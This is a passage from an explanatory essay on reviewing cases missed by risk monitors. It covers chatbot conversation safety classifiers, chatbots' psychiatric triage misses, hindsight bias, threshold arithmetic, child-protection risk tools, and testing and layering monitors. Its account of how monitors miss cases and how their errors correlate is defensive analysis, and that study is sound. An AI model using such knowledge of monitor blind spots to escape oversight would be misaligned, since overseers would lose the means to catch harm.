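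The chatbots' written rationales suggest that the misses share a cause. In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbot described a serious collapse, a loss of the ability to stay safe or some other continuing harm, but still chose the lower level. It often justified this by noting that a standard sign of emergency, such as active suicidal intent or current violence, was absent. This fits the table, where the chatbots missed no emergency in which suicide was the main danger. They may have learned to look for a few well-known signs and to underrate the danger to people who show none of them but can no longer look after themselves.

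This is still only a suspected cause, because Weilnhammer and colleagues audited the rationales only for the misses. If the chatbots also noted the absence of suicidal intent in many emergencies that they got right, the remark would explain little. The vignettes may also have prompted it. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to include relevant negatives, meaning symptoms that a clinician would ask about and that the patient does not have, so the chatbots may have been repeating part of the message.

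A model's stated rationale also may not be the real reason for its answer. The researchers asked for the label before the rationale, so a chatbot that writes its answer in order has already chosen the label when it begins to explain. Some of these chatbots reason before they answer, but the rationale may not match that reasoning. In two of the misses, the chatbots recommended immediate hospital care for a confused man with hypothermia and a head injury but labelled him as able to wait a day or two.

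Changing the input would be a better test than reading the rationale. A researcher could delete the sentence about suicidal intent from the panic vignette and send it to the seven chatbots again. If their answers stayed the same, that sentence was probably not the reason for them. If the answers changed, the researcher could next ask clinicians to write new emergencies, some with a standard sign and some without, and then predict which ones the chatbots will miss before running them.

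Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that when the chatbots erred, they usually overstated the urgency. The researchers therefore worked out a rule for each chatbot that converted its labels into more accurate ones. When they applied the rules to newly written messages, average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%. But the new messages described the same 112 vignettes, so, as the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't show that the rules would work for new patients.

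### How knowing the outcome changes a review

People who review a missed case also make errors, and one of these is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. Fischhoff (2003) demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, using short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each description had four possible outcomes. One group of students estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups did the same, but Fischhoff first told each group that a different one of the four had happened.

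Students who knew nothing about the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened. In two further experiments, he asked people to set their knowledge aside:

| What Fischhoff asked people who believed they knew the outcome | Average increase in its probability |
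|---|---|
| How likely was it? | 10.8 points |
| What would you have answered if you hadn't known? | 9.2 points |
| What did other students answer, who didn't know? | 8.7 points |

Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. The outcome also changed which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed that the British had won gave much more weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution after early defeats.

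Attempts to replicate this experiment have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication from 2021 with 890 people and two failed ones, the later from 2025. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the effect is probably real, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that it is always ten percentage points.

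Knowing about an attack can distort how a reviewer reads the messages that came before it. The alleged Florida State University shooter asked when the student union was busiest. A reviewer who knows about the attack will read that question as a warning, while someone who doesn't may think he wanted to avoid the lunch queue.

*Outcome bias*, a separate problem, makes people judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly, even when they know exactly how likely the bad ending was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a doctor approved a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, on a scale from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly correct). Across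 all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

Students might have suspected that the doctor knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Most people seem to know that judging a decision by its outcome is a mistake. In the first experiment, the researchers asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave better ratings to decisions that turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a repeat of that experiment with 692 people, who also rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

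Experts show this bias too. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthetists to review pairs of cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent. Someone reviewing a monitor's miss after a death should expect the same bias in their own judgment, even if the low score was correct.

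People may also judge software's mistakes more harshly than each other's, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called *algorithm aversion* in a 2015 study. Participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. After a shocking miss, an operator could go back to relying on staff who miss more cases than the monitor did. Losing trust is reasonable if the review finds a cause that will recur, but the operator should still check how often the alternative misses the same kind of case.

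### Reading the case without its ending

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome barely works, so it is better to withhold it. Doctors who run breast cancer screening have long experience with this. When a cancer appears after a clear screening result and before the next appointment (an *interval cancer*), reviewers go back to the earlier mammogram to judge whether the radiologist should have seen it.

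*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which some reviewers knew they were reading mammograms from women with interval cancers, while others read the same images mixed into their routine work. The reviewers who knew were more likely to report signs of cancer. Some screening programmes therefore put the old images into the routine workflow, but mixing them with normal mammograms is more common.

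*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a blinded review followed by an informed one in the To-Be 1 trial. Five radiologists first read 110 negative screening examinations from women who were later found to have cancer. In 53 of them, none of the five marked anything suspicious, so the researchers counted those examinations as correctly read. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 alongside the later images and decided together whether the cancer had been obvious at the time.

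The first stage does not show that a good radiologist would have caught 57 of the cancers, because with five readers, at least one will often mark something even on a healthy image. If each reader independently marked one healthy image in ten, 41% of healthy images would be marked by at least one reader. Reviewers therefore need to see cases that ended harmlessly as controls, without being told how any case ended.

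The same design would work for the man who threatened his colleague. The operator could mix his conversation with 40 other unflagged conversations containing threats that were never carried out, and ask ten reviewers which ones they would have escalated. The controls should resemble the missed case, because anyone could pick out a threat from among conversations about recipes.

| Reviewers who flag the missed conversation | Share of the controls they flag | What it suggests |
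|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 5% | The text contained a warning that the monitor should have used |
| 9 of 10 | 85% | People would flag almost any threat like this one |
| 1 of 10 | 5% | The conversation looked harmless to people as well |

Only the first result is strong evidence that the monitor overlooked something visible. Even then, what people noticed may not predict violence, so the operator would still have to test it on new cases.

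Blinding reviewers is difficult when a case is famous. Few people in Canada could read the Tumbler Ridge chats without recognising them. An operator can change names and places or use reviewers in another country. Where that fails, it can at least control the order in which reviewers see the evidence. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes a review in which two radiologists read each screening image before seeing the image that revealed the cancer, to limit hindsight bias. Reviewers of a conversation could similarly read one message at a time and record a judgement before reading the next. The radiologists also had a middle category for signs that were visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed.

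### What the outcome is still good for

A critic could object that blinding discards the outcome, which is the most informative fact about the case. Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes can be evidence, and describe two ways this happens. First, an outcome can change beliefs about how likely such outcomes are. Someone who draws a red card from an unfamiliar deck learns a little about the deck, but would learn nothing about an ordinary deck, because they already know that half of its cards are red. Second, an outcome can suggest what the decision-maker knew, if nobody else has that information.

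Under blinded review, the operator still selects the case because of its outcome and counts the miss when estimating how often low-risk labels are wrong. It withholds the outcome only from the reviewers who judge how dangerous the conversation looked at the time. The outcome adds nothing to that judgment that they can't get from the conversation itself.

After those people record their answers, they can learn the outcome and read the case again. A radiologist who knows where the tumour appeared may find a faint shadow that everyone had missed, and a reviewer who knows about the attack may find a phrase that matters. These findings are useful ideas about what the system should look for, but they are also the ideas most likely to come from hindsight, so they belong at the fifth step of the review and still have to pass the sixth.

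The second use matters when the records are missing. Baron and Hershey point out that judging people by results makes the most sense when there is little other evidence, especially if they have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew. An outsider who can't see the conversation, the score or the threshold has little to judge by except the outcome. An operator that complains about being judged in hindsight can fix this by releasing those records, under some controls, to reviewers who don't know which case ended badly.

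## How much a miss should count against false alarms

How much harm a miss caused and how much we can learn from it about the system are separate questions. The harm matters most when somebody sets the threshold, because that person has to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose acting on a case costs C, whether or not the case is serious. The harm costs H if it happens, and acting prevents a share e of it. For a case with a probability p of harm, acting saves p × H × e on average, so it is worth the cost when that is more than C:

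Act if p > C ÷ (H × e)

If the monitor's operator thinks the harm is 2,000 times as bad as an intervention, and interventions prevent it one time in four, the risk threshold for intervening is 1 ÷ (2,000 × 0.25), or 0.2%. If interventions worked half the time, it would be 0.1%. If they never worked, no risk would be high enough to justify intervening.

Doctors have reasoned this way since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gives a formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adapts the formula to predictions of an outcome, such as another blood clot. The adapted formula divides the harm of treatment by the share of outcomes that treatment prevents, then multiplies the result by how bad the patient considers that harm relative to the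 outcome. A patient who dreads a serious bleed twice as much as a clot should therefore have twice the threshold for taking a blood thinner as a patient who dreads both equally.

An operator that can't put a price on a death can ask how many interventions it would accept to prevent one. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues multiply that number by the share of harm an intervention prevents, then divide 1 by the result to get the risk threshold for acting. If interventions work one time in four, accepting 2,000 of them again gives a threshold of 0.2%. The same formula can show what weighting an existing threshold implies. With equally effective interventions, an operator that acts only when the risk is above 5% is implicitly treating a death as 80 times as bad as an intervention.

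### Net benefit

To compare whole systems, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure called *net benefit*. For a threshold t, it is:

Net benefit = serious cases caught − false alarms × t ÷ (1 − t)

If t is the lowest risk at which someone would act, the fraction t ÷ (1 − t) is the weight they give a false alarm relative to a miss. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

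Suppose the operator lowers the monitor's threshold after a miss, which raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and reduces specificity from 95% to 85%. The monitor now catches 90 of the 100 serious cases instead of 80, but false alarms rise from 4,995 to 14,985. That is 999 more false alarms for each extra case caught. If intervention works one time in four, the ten extra catches prevent 2.5 harms, with 3,996 more false alarms for each harm prevented.

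The operator could truthfully report about 167 false alarms per serious case caught, but that average hides the price of the last ten. Whether they are worth it depends on the exchange rate:

| Act above a risk of | False alarms that one catch is worth | Net benefit, original threshold | Net benefit, lowered threshold | Net benefit, flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | −22 | −216 | −1,939 |
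| 0.2% | 499 | 70 | 60 | −100 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 78 | 83 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 80 | 89 | 90 |

Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold probability of 2%, the monitor does worse than that, because only 1.6% of the cases it flags are serious. The original and lowered flagging thresholds have the same net benefit at a threshold probability of 0.1%, which is the share of the 10,000 newly flagged cases that are serious. If interventions work one time in four, the lowered flagging threshold is better only when the harm is more than 4,000 times as bad as an intervention.

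Vickers and colleagues point out that the threshold already accounts for the effect of treatment. The same monitor could be worth running where a good crisis team responds to its flags, but not where nobody reads them.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm in medicine can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. But the patient also stands to gain from the test, so one person can weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a miss. In other fields, a false alarm often harms someone other than the person a correct alarm would protect.

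Chicago police scored hundreds of thousands of people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, officers used the scores to choose people for targeted arrests, and the list included people who had never been charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession. The city's inspector general found that the model relied too heavily on arrest records, so an arrest for a non-violent misdemeanour was enough to put someone on the list.

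English social workers investigate a family when they have reason to suspect that a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. *How child protection's 'investigative turn' impacts on poor and deprived communities* (Bilson, Featherstone and Martin, 2017) reports that these investigations rose by 93% between 2009–10 and 2015–16, to 172,290. The number that led to no child protection plan rose from 45,000 to 108,980. Not all of these were false alarms, because some will have led to other help and in others social workers may have missed real abuse. The paper also cites research showing that parents are very unlikely to accept help after an investigation, even when they badly need it. A false alarm can therefore make it harder to protect the same child later.

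The Family Rights Group, a charity that advises families, uses a narrower count of children whom social workers investigated and found to be neither suffering significant harm nor at risk of it. That count rose from 23,080 in 2012–13 to 85,120 in 2024–25.

A false alarm could send police to a chatbot user's home over a short story, a joke or a plea for help. Other users who hear about it might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. These harms matter more now that OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referring users to the police, but they are hard to count because people who stay silent leave no record.

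False alarms can also cause misses by adding to reviewers' work. Lowering the monitor's threshold nearly triples the flags, from 5,075 to 15,075. In the earlier example, reviewers escalated 60 of the 80 serious cases that the monitor flagged, or 75%. The lower threshold flags 90 serious cases, but if the extra work reduced the share escalated to below two-thirds, reviewers would escalate fewer than 60, and the more sensitive monitor would protect fewer people.

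### "One death is too many"

After a death, people often make an argument like this:

1. The system rated somebody low-risk, and that person died.
2. A flag would have prevented the death.
3. No death of this kind is acceptable.
4. An organisation must scrap or tighten any system that allows an unacceptable death.
5. The organisation must therefore scrap this system or tighten it.

Records usually show whether the system rated the person low-risk, but it is harder to know whether a flag would have saved them. If interventions work one time in four, a flag would have given this person a 25% chance of being saved.

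"Unacceptable" can mean that the death was terrible and that people should work to prevent others like it. Hardly anyone would disagree, but it doesn't follow that the organisation should scrap the system. That conclusion follows only if "unacceptable" means that no policy may allow such a death, and this standard rules out every available policy. The table assumes, for illustration, that staff working without the monitor would find half of the serious cases and raise as many false alarms as the monitor does.

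| Policy | False alarms | Harms prevented | Harms that still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Staff judgement alone | 4,995 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| The monitor | 4,995 | 20 | 80 |
| The monitor with a lowered threshold | 14,985 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Intervene in every case | 99,900 | 25 | 75 |

Scrapping the monitor and tightening it would have opposite effects on the number of deaths, so the same death can't be a good reason for both. Anyone who proposes a change has to say what would replace the current system and why fewer people would die.

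Human judgement often replaces a classifier or monitor, and it misses cases too. Sidebotham, Brandon and colleagues (2016), in *Pathways to harm, pathways to protection*, studied 293 official reviews of cases in which a child in England died or suffered serious harm between 2011 and 2014. Of these children, 36 (12%) were on a child protection plan at the time. Among 48 children who died from physical abuse, only two had ever been on one.

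These figures show that a system run by people can leave most of the worst cases outside its high-risk group, as VioGén did. They don't show that the social workers were bad at judging risk. About 0.4% of English children were on a plan, so children on plans appeared in the reviews about 30 times as often as expected from their share of the population. The plans may also have prevented some deaths, and social workers had never heard of some of the other children. If staff would catch more serious cases than the software for the same number of false alarms, the organisation should drop the software. It needs to compare the two on the same cases, because the death alone can't show which is better.

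### When a miss should stop the system

A more careful version of the argument is that when a missed harm is very grave, or is plainly what the system was there to prevent, the operator should stop using the system until it can explain the miss. An operator can apologise for a false alarm and sometimes make up for it, but nobody can undo a death. Until somebody knows the cause, the system may miss the next similar case too. The operator also usually holds the records needed to find the cause, and a pause gives it a reason to investigate quickly.

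Medicine's category of "never events" seems to support this. The health service in England has kept a list of them since 2009, and NHS England's *Never Events framework* defines them as "wholly preventable" because strong protective barriers exist and every provider should have put them in place. One such barrier is a connector shaped so that a syringe of medicine can't fit the wrong line. Provisional data in Higgs LLP's *What do NHS Never Events mean for patients?* show that 403 never events still happened between April 2025 and March 2026.

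An incident counts as a never event if a reliable barrier against it exists, regardless of how much harm it causes. NHS England points out that many never events do no serious lasting harm. By the same standard, a monitor's never events would be failures of its guaranteed parts, such as a rule that sends every message with a certain phrase to a reviewer. A statistical classifier with 80% sensitivity offers no such guarantee, so its ordinary misses, even fatal ones, would not qualify.

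The category has also worked poorly in medicine. In a 2024 consultation, only 8% of respondents considered the framework effective, and 66% called it unfit for purpose. Some events on the list lacked strong enough barriers to prevent them, and staff said the name encouraged blame. NHS England is looking for a replacement that wouldn't require every listed event to be wholly preventable. In the meantime, hospitals must record never events and learn from them, which is much milder than closing the operating theatre.

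### Where the two views part

The main argument against a pause is that switching off a monitor, unlike switching off a reactor, leaves people less protected. The imaginary monitor prevents 20 harms per 100,000 cases. Suppose the investigation finds a repair that raises sensitivity to 90% without extra false alarms, preventing 2.5 more harms per 100,000 cases. If the pause lasted 100,000 cases and nobody took over the monitor's work, the repaired monitor would need another 800,000 cases to make up for the 20 harms it would have prevented. The operator could probably have found the same repair without switching the monitor off.

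This reply is weaker when people use a low rating to refuse help. The judge who denied Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order cited her negligible VioGén rating, so the rating may have contributed to her death. After a miss like that, the police could keep acting on high ratings while courts stop treating low ones as a reason to refuse protection. This would do far less harm than switching the tool off, and it seems justified even before anyone knows why the tool missed the case.

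Some disagreement remains even when both sides accept the arithmetic, because the threshold formula relies on the assumption that enough small burdens on different people can outweigh one death. Someone who rejects this completely has to set the threshold at zero and intervene with everybody, which few people would accept. A more moderate critic could say that some burdens are too trivial to count against a life. That is plausible if the monitor responds by showing a helpline number, but much less so if it sends armed police. Many arguments about thresholds might be easier to resolve if people first agreed on what a flag will trigger.

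Defenders of a system and bereaved families may still disagree about who has to prove what. Defenders tend to want evidence of a fault before anyone stops using the system, while families may want evidence that it is sound before anyone keeps using it. The families have the better case when the operator holds all the records and has followed up few of the cases the system rated low-risk. Their case is less convincing when the operator has published a full count of misses and the only alternative is known to miss more.

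### England after Baby P

Peter Connelly, whom newspapers called Baby P, died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, and his case became national news in November 2008. According to The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P*, he was on the at-risk register when he died. The failure was therefore in how the authorities protected him after they had flagged him.

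Councils across England nevertheless began asking courts for more care orders, which give a council parental responsibility for a child and can lead to the child's removal from home. Applications rose from 592 in November 2008 to 716 in December and 739 the following March, the highest monthly figure on record, as CYP Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* (2009) reported. Guy, Blessington and Green (2012), in *Three weeks in November... three years on*, give the yearly totals:

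| Year | Applications for care orders |
|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 6,323 |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 |
| 2009–10 | 8,832 |
| 2010–11 | 9,204 |
| 2011–12 | 10,218 |

The case probably explains only part of this 62% rise. Macleod, Hart and colleagues (2010) found in *The impact of the Baby Peter case on applications for care orders* that applications had dipped in early 2008, perhaps because of new court procedures, and were already rising again before the publicity. Council staff also mentioned demographic changes and better detection of neglect.

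The extra applications don't seem to have been mostly false alarms. Guy and colleagues surveyed the guardians whom courts appoint to represent children, asking about 247 applications from November 2011. The guardians considered 67% well timed, 29% late and only 4% premature. In 85% of cases they saw no alternative to going to court. In an earlier survey, most guardians said councils were acting sooner on families who already met the legal test, rather than applying a looser one. However, the guardians worked for Cafcass, the agency that ran the survey, and they saw only the cases that reached court, so they couldn't judge the many investigations that ended earlier.

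The rise also strained the service. Macleod and colleagues describe very high workloads, falling morale and the loss of experienced staff, all of which could lead to new misses.

It is much less clear whether fewer children died. The categories that Sidebotham and colleagues used imply about 32 reviewed deaths a year directly caused by maltreatment in 2007–09, 30 in 2009–11 and 28 in 2011–14. They found no statistically significant change, but the numbers are so small that the underlying rate could have done anything from falling 35% to rising 25% between the first and last periods. In BASW's *We're investigating more, not protecting children better*, Bilson says more firmly that serious harm and deaths have not fallen despite a tripling of investigations. That is a good reason to doubt that more investigations save many lives, but deaths might have risen without them. Earlier care orders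 may also have spared children years of neglect, which a count of deaths doesn't measure.

### Illinois abandons its risk scores

After a series of child deaths, George Sheldon took over the Illinois child welfare department in 2015 and promised reforms. A $366,000 prediction programme called Rapid Safety Feedback was central to them, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*. When someone reported suspected abuse to the state hotline, the software scored the child from 1 to 100 for the risk of serious injury or death over the next two years.

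In December 2017 Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the programme. She told the newspaper that it "didn't seem to be predicting much" and, according to the Associated Press (2017), that it wasn't predicting any of the bad cases. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'* reports that the programme had given about 4,100 children a 90% probability of harm and failed to flag some who died.

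Eckerd Connects, the non-profit that ran the programme with a software company, replied that the 4,100 were less than 3% of more than 150,000 cases over two years, and that only 369 children had the highest risk. This is a fair answer to the complaint about too many flags, since even the imaginary monitor flags 5% of its cases, but it doesn't address the complaint about the 90%. If that figure had been a calibrated probability, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. A caseworker who believed the score would have treated thousands of children as almost certain to die or be seriously injured, and one who had learned to distrust it might have ignored a child in real danger.

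Walker's claim that the software missed the bad cases is harder to judge. The deaths she heard about were not a random sample, and even a useful tool could have missed several of them. The department could have tested her claim by looking at all the children who died or were seriously injured, and comparing how many had high scores with how many its caseworkers had considered high-risk.

The department planned instead to improve how it linked investigations of the same family, and considered asking for a change in the law so it could keep records of unproven allegations. Better records might have helped caseworkers spot a pattern of abuse, though they could also have kept innocent families under suspicion for longer. To find out whether children were safer without the scores, the state would have had to compare serious injuries and deaths among reported children before and after it stopped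 using them.

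## Changing the monitor after a miss

Illinois stopped using its risk scores altogether, the most drastic change an organisation can make after a miss. Most faults have a narrower remedy, and the wrong remedy can be expensive without preventing the next miss. For example, if a reviewer dismissed a classifier's flag, retraining the classifier would not fix the problem.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

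| What the review found | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never received the case, or received partial information | Better inputs | Less privacy for everyone |
| Scores rank cases well but are too low | Recalibration | More flags at the same threshold |
| Scores don't separate serious cases from harmless ones | Retraining with more useful information | Scores change for other kinds of case too |
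| The score was right, but the threshold was too high | A lower threshold | More false alarms |
| The monitor has a blind spot that another method doesn't share | A second check | False alarms from both |
| Reviewers dismissed a flag or applied a rule inconsistently | Clearer rules for reviewers | More cases passed on, less room for judgement |
| People treated a low rating as proof of safety | A more modest label | Almost none |
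| Another method catches more for the same false alarms | Withdrawal | Whatever the other method costs |

If the review found no fault, the right change may be none.

Recalibration usually means adding the same number to the log odds of every score, chosen so that the average score matches the share of cases that turn out serious. System B's scores were ten times too low. Recalibration raises its score for ordinary cases from 0.1% to about 1.2%, close to the true risk of 1%, and its score for worrying cases from 3% to about 28%, close to the true risk of 30%.

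Recalibration can also create misses. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected a lung-cancer model for a group of patients in whom the event it predicted was less common. The system either released a patient without review or sent the case to a person. After the correction, it sent fewer cases for review and released more patients, some of whom had the event.

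The rules reviewers follow can fail even when every warning reaches them. A teenager who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024 had already been referred three times to Prevent, the government's anti-terrorism programme. According to the home secretary's statement in the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), officials did not pass him on for a fuller assessment because he had no fixed ideology. This went against the guidance, but the thresholds were unclear and staff applied them inconsistently. Officials also judged each referral separately.

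Suppose one person in 10,000 is dangerous, and each referral multiplies the odds of danger by five. One referral raises the risk to 0.05%, which is below a threshold of 0.2%. Three unrelated referrals multiply the odds by 125 and raise the risk to 1.2%, though they add much less if all three describe the same incident. A reviewer who looks at the referrals one at a time will dismiss the case three times. Requiring reviewers to read earlier referrals would fix this without changing the threshold.

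Replacing "low risk" with "not flagged" doesn't catch more cases, but the change might have made it harder for a Spanish judge to cite a negligible rating when he refused Stefany González Escarraman protection. An organisation can check whether the new wording works by comparing how often staff refuse help to people with each label.

### Fitting the monitor to its last miss

After the monitor missed the man who ended his threat with "haha", the operator's quickest fix would be to flag every threat that contains laughter. That rule would have caught him, but so would a rule that flags everybody, so catching the case that prompted the change is weak evidence that the new rule is better.

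Only two of the 3,000 earlier threats with laughter were serious, so the rule would have raised about 1,500 false alarms per serious case. An operator that acts at a risk of 0.2% should accept no more than 499 false alarms per serious case. The true risk of such threats seems to be about 0.07%, so the monitor's score of 0.01% was too low. A score of 0.07% would still have been below the threshold, although with only two serious cases, the true risk could be as high as 0.24%. A better repair would use whatever distinguished this man from other people who joke about violence, perhaps that he named a day and a place.

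If developers add the missed conversation to the training data and the retrained model flags it, the model may only have memorised that conversation. Retraining also changes the scores of unrelated cases, so some that the old version caught may now fall below the threshold.

### Testing the change before using it

An operator should run both the old and new versions on serious cases that nobody used to design the change, to see whether the new version catches more of them. The operator should also run both on ordinary traffic, to see how many more flags the new version raises.

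Suppose the old version catches 80 of 100 fresh serious cases and the new one catches 88. The new version catches 11 that the old one missed, but misses three that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would happen about 3% of the time. The operator then runs both on 10,000 ordinary cases, where the old version raises 508 flags and the new one 760. This takes little work because nearly all the cases are harmless and nobody has to follow them up. Over 100,000 cases, the new version would raise about 2,500 extra flags and catch eight more serious cases. That is about 315 extra flags for each additional serious case caught, which is worthwhile for an operator that would accept 499.

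MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used a similar pair of tests in the opposite situation, when it had too many false alarms. It uses language models as evaluators to look for 21 kinds of failure in its products' output. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that a second model re-examined 140,000 apparent failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The team rewrote the evaluators' instructions to ignore borderline cases, chose the best model for each evaluator, and in most cases required several runs to agree before raising a flag. They tested the changes on 2,482 invented difficult cases and 570 invented severe failures:

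| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the difficult cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (49%) |
| Severe failures caught, lowest of the 21 evaluators | 73% | 100% |

The fall in false alarms is convincing, at least for cases like these. The perfect result on severe failures is weaker evidence. One evaluator had only 12 severe cases, and Rohlfs and colleagues calculate that catching all 12 is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%. They also made the severe cases deliberately unambiguous and used them to choose the final settings, rejecting any setting for the most critical evaluators that missed a severe case. The 100% is therefore partly a result of how they chose the settings, and a new set of severe cases would be a fairer test.

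Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting their patients into three groups. They use one to correct the scores, another to set the threshold and the last to judge the result. Finding enough serious cases for all three is difficult. To get 50 serious cases in each group at a base rate of one in 1,000, the imaginary monitor's operator would have to follow up about 150,000 cases.

### When a second layer shares the first one's errors

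If one check misses 10% of serious cases, adding another that also misses 10% seems to reduce the misses to 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. This is correct only if the two checks' errors are independent. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

Share missed by both = 0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation | Missed by both | Misses in 1,000 serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
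| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Suppose a tenth of serious threats look like jokes, and each of two checks misses 55% of those but only 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the checks err independently within each kind of threat, both will miss about 3.3% of all serious cases, roughly three times the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Buying the second check from another company may not help much. In the psychiatric study, seven chatbots from four companies underestimated the same emergency.

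The correlation between two layers' errors can determine whether the second layer is worth adding. If the operator adds a second layer that performs as well as the imaginary monitor, and flags any case that either layer flags, the second layer would wrongly flag about 4,745 of the harmless cases that the first left alone. If the errors were independent, it would catch 16 of the 20 misses, with about 297 false alarms for each miss caught. If it caught only eight, there would be 593 for each, more than the 499 that the operator is willing to accept. To estimate how many it would catch, the operator should run the second layer on cases that the first one missed, preferably misses from a random audit, because its overall sensitivity doesn't show how well it detects those cases.

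Requiring layers to agree has the opposite effect. If five independent runs each flag 90% of serious cases, a system that raises a flag only when all five do will catch just 59%. MagicSchool's evaluators probably avoided this because they ran the same model repeatedly on obvious failures, so the runs nearly always agreed.

### Setting a threshold that caps the miss rate

After a miss, an operator may want to promise that the monitor will miss no more than 10% of serious cases. To support that promise, the operator can collect n new serious cases, score them, and set the threshold at the lowest score. The monitor will then miss more than 10% of future serious cases only if all n cases came from the 90% with the highest scores. The chance of that is 0.9ⁿ, which is 9.8% for 22 cases, so with 22 cases the operator can be 90% confident in the promise.

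Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, use the same formula to work out how many cases they need to certify a surgical safety check. They give minimums of 22 cases for a cap of 10% and 45 for a cap of 5%, and the formula gives 230 for 1%. The last column below allows the threshold to miss one of the cases used to set it:

| Cap on the miss rate | Cap holds on average | 90% confidence, no misses | 90% confidence, one miss |
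|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 cases | 22 cases | 38 cases |
| 5% | 19 cases | 45 cases | 77 cases |
| 1% | 99 cases | 230 cases | 388 cases |

The second column is for a weaker promise, which Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare with the stronger one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Under this promise, if many operators each set a threshold this way, their miss rates would average no more than the cap. An individual operator could do much worse. With nine cases, its threshold has a 39% chance of missing more than 10%. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stronger promise when a single failure would have serious consequences and enough cases are available, though it requires a more cautious threshold.

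Neither guarantee means much if it covers all cases together. In the lung-cancer study, 22.8% of patients had the event. A guarantee of being right for 90% of all patients would still allow the system to be wrong for 44% of the patients who had the event, if all its errors fell in that group (10 ÷ 22.8 = 0.44). If only one case in 1,000 is serious, a system could meet such a guarantee and still miss every serious case.

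A monitor can meet an average error limit for serious cases and still exceed it in a subgroup of them. The surgical software watches video of gallbladder operations and confirms that the anatomy is clearly exposed before the surgeon places the first clip. A false confirmation is its equivalent of a miss, because it could contribute to a bile duct injury. With a threshold meant to keep false confirmations at 10% on average, the software wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 videos (21%) that only one of three experts had accepted. Xiang and colleagues then set a stricter threshold that had to meet the 10% limit for these disputed videos as well, and the software wrongly confirmed two of them. The upper limit on the false confirmation rate was still 15%, so the test alone doesn't prove that the rate is below 10%.

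With the stricter threshold, the software also confirmed only 10% of good views on time, down from 35%, so surgeons would have to check the other 90% without its help.

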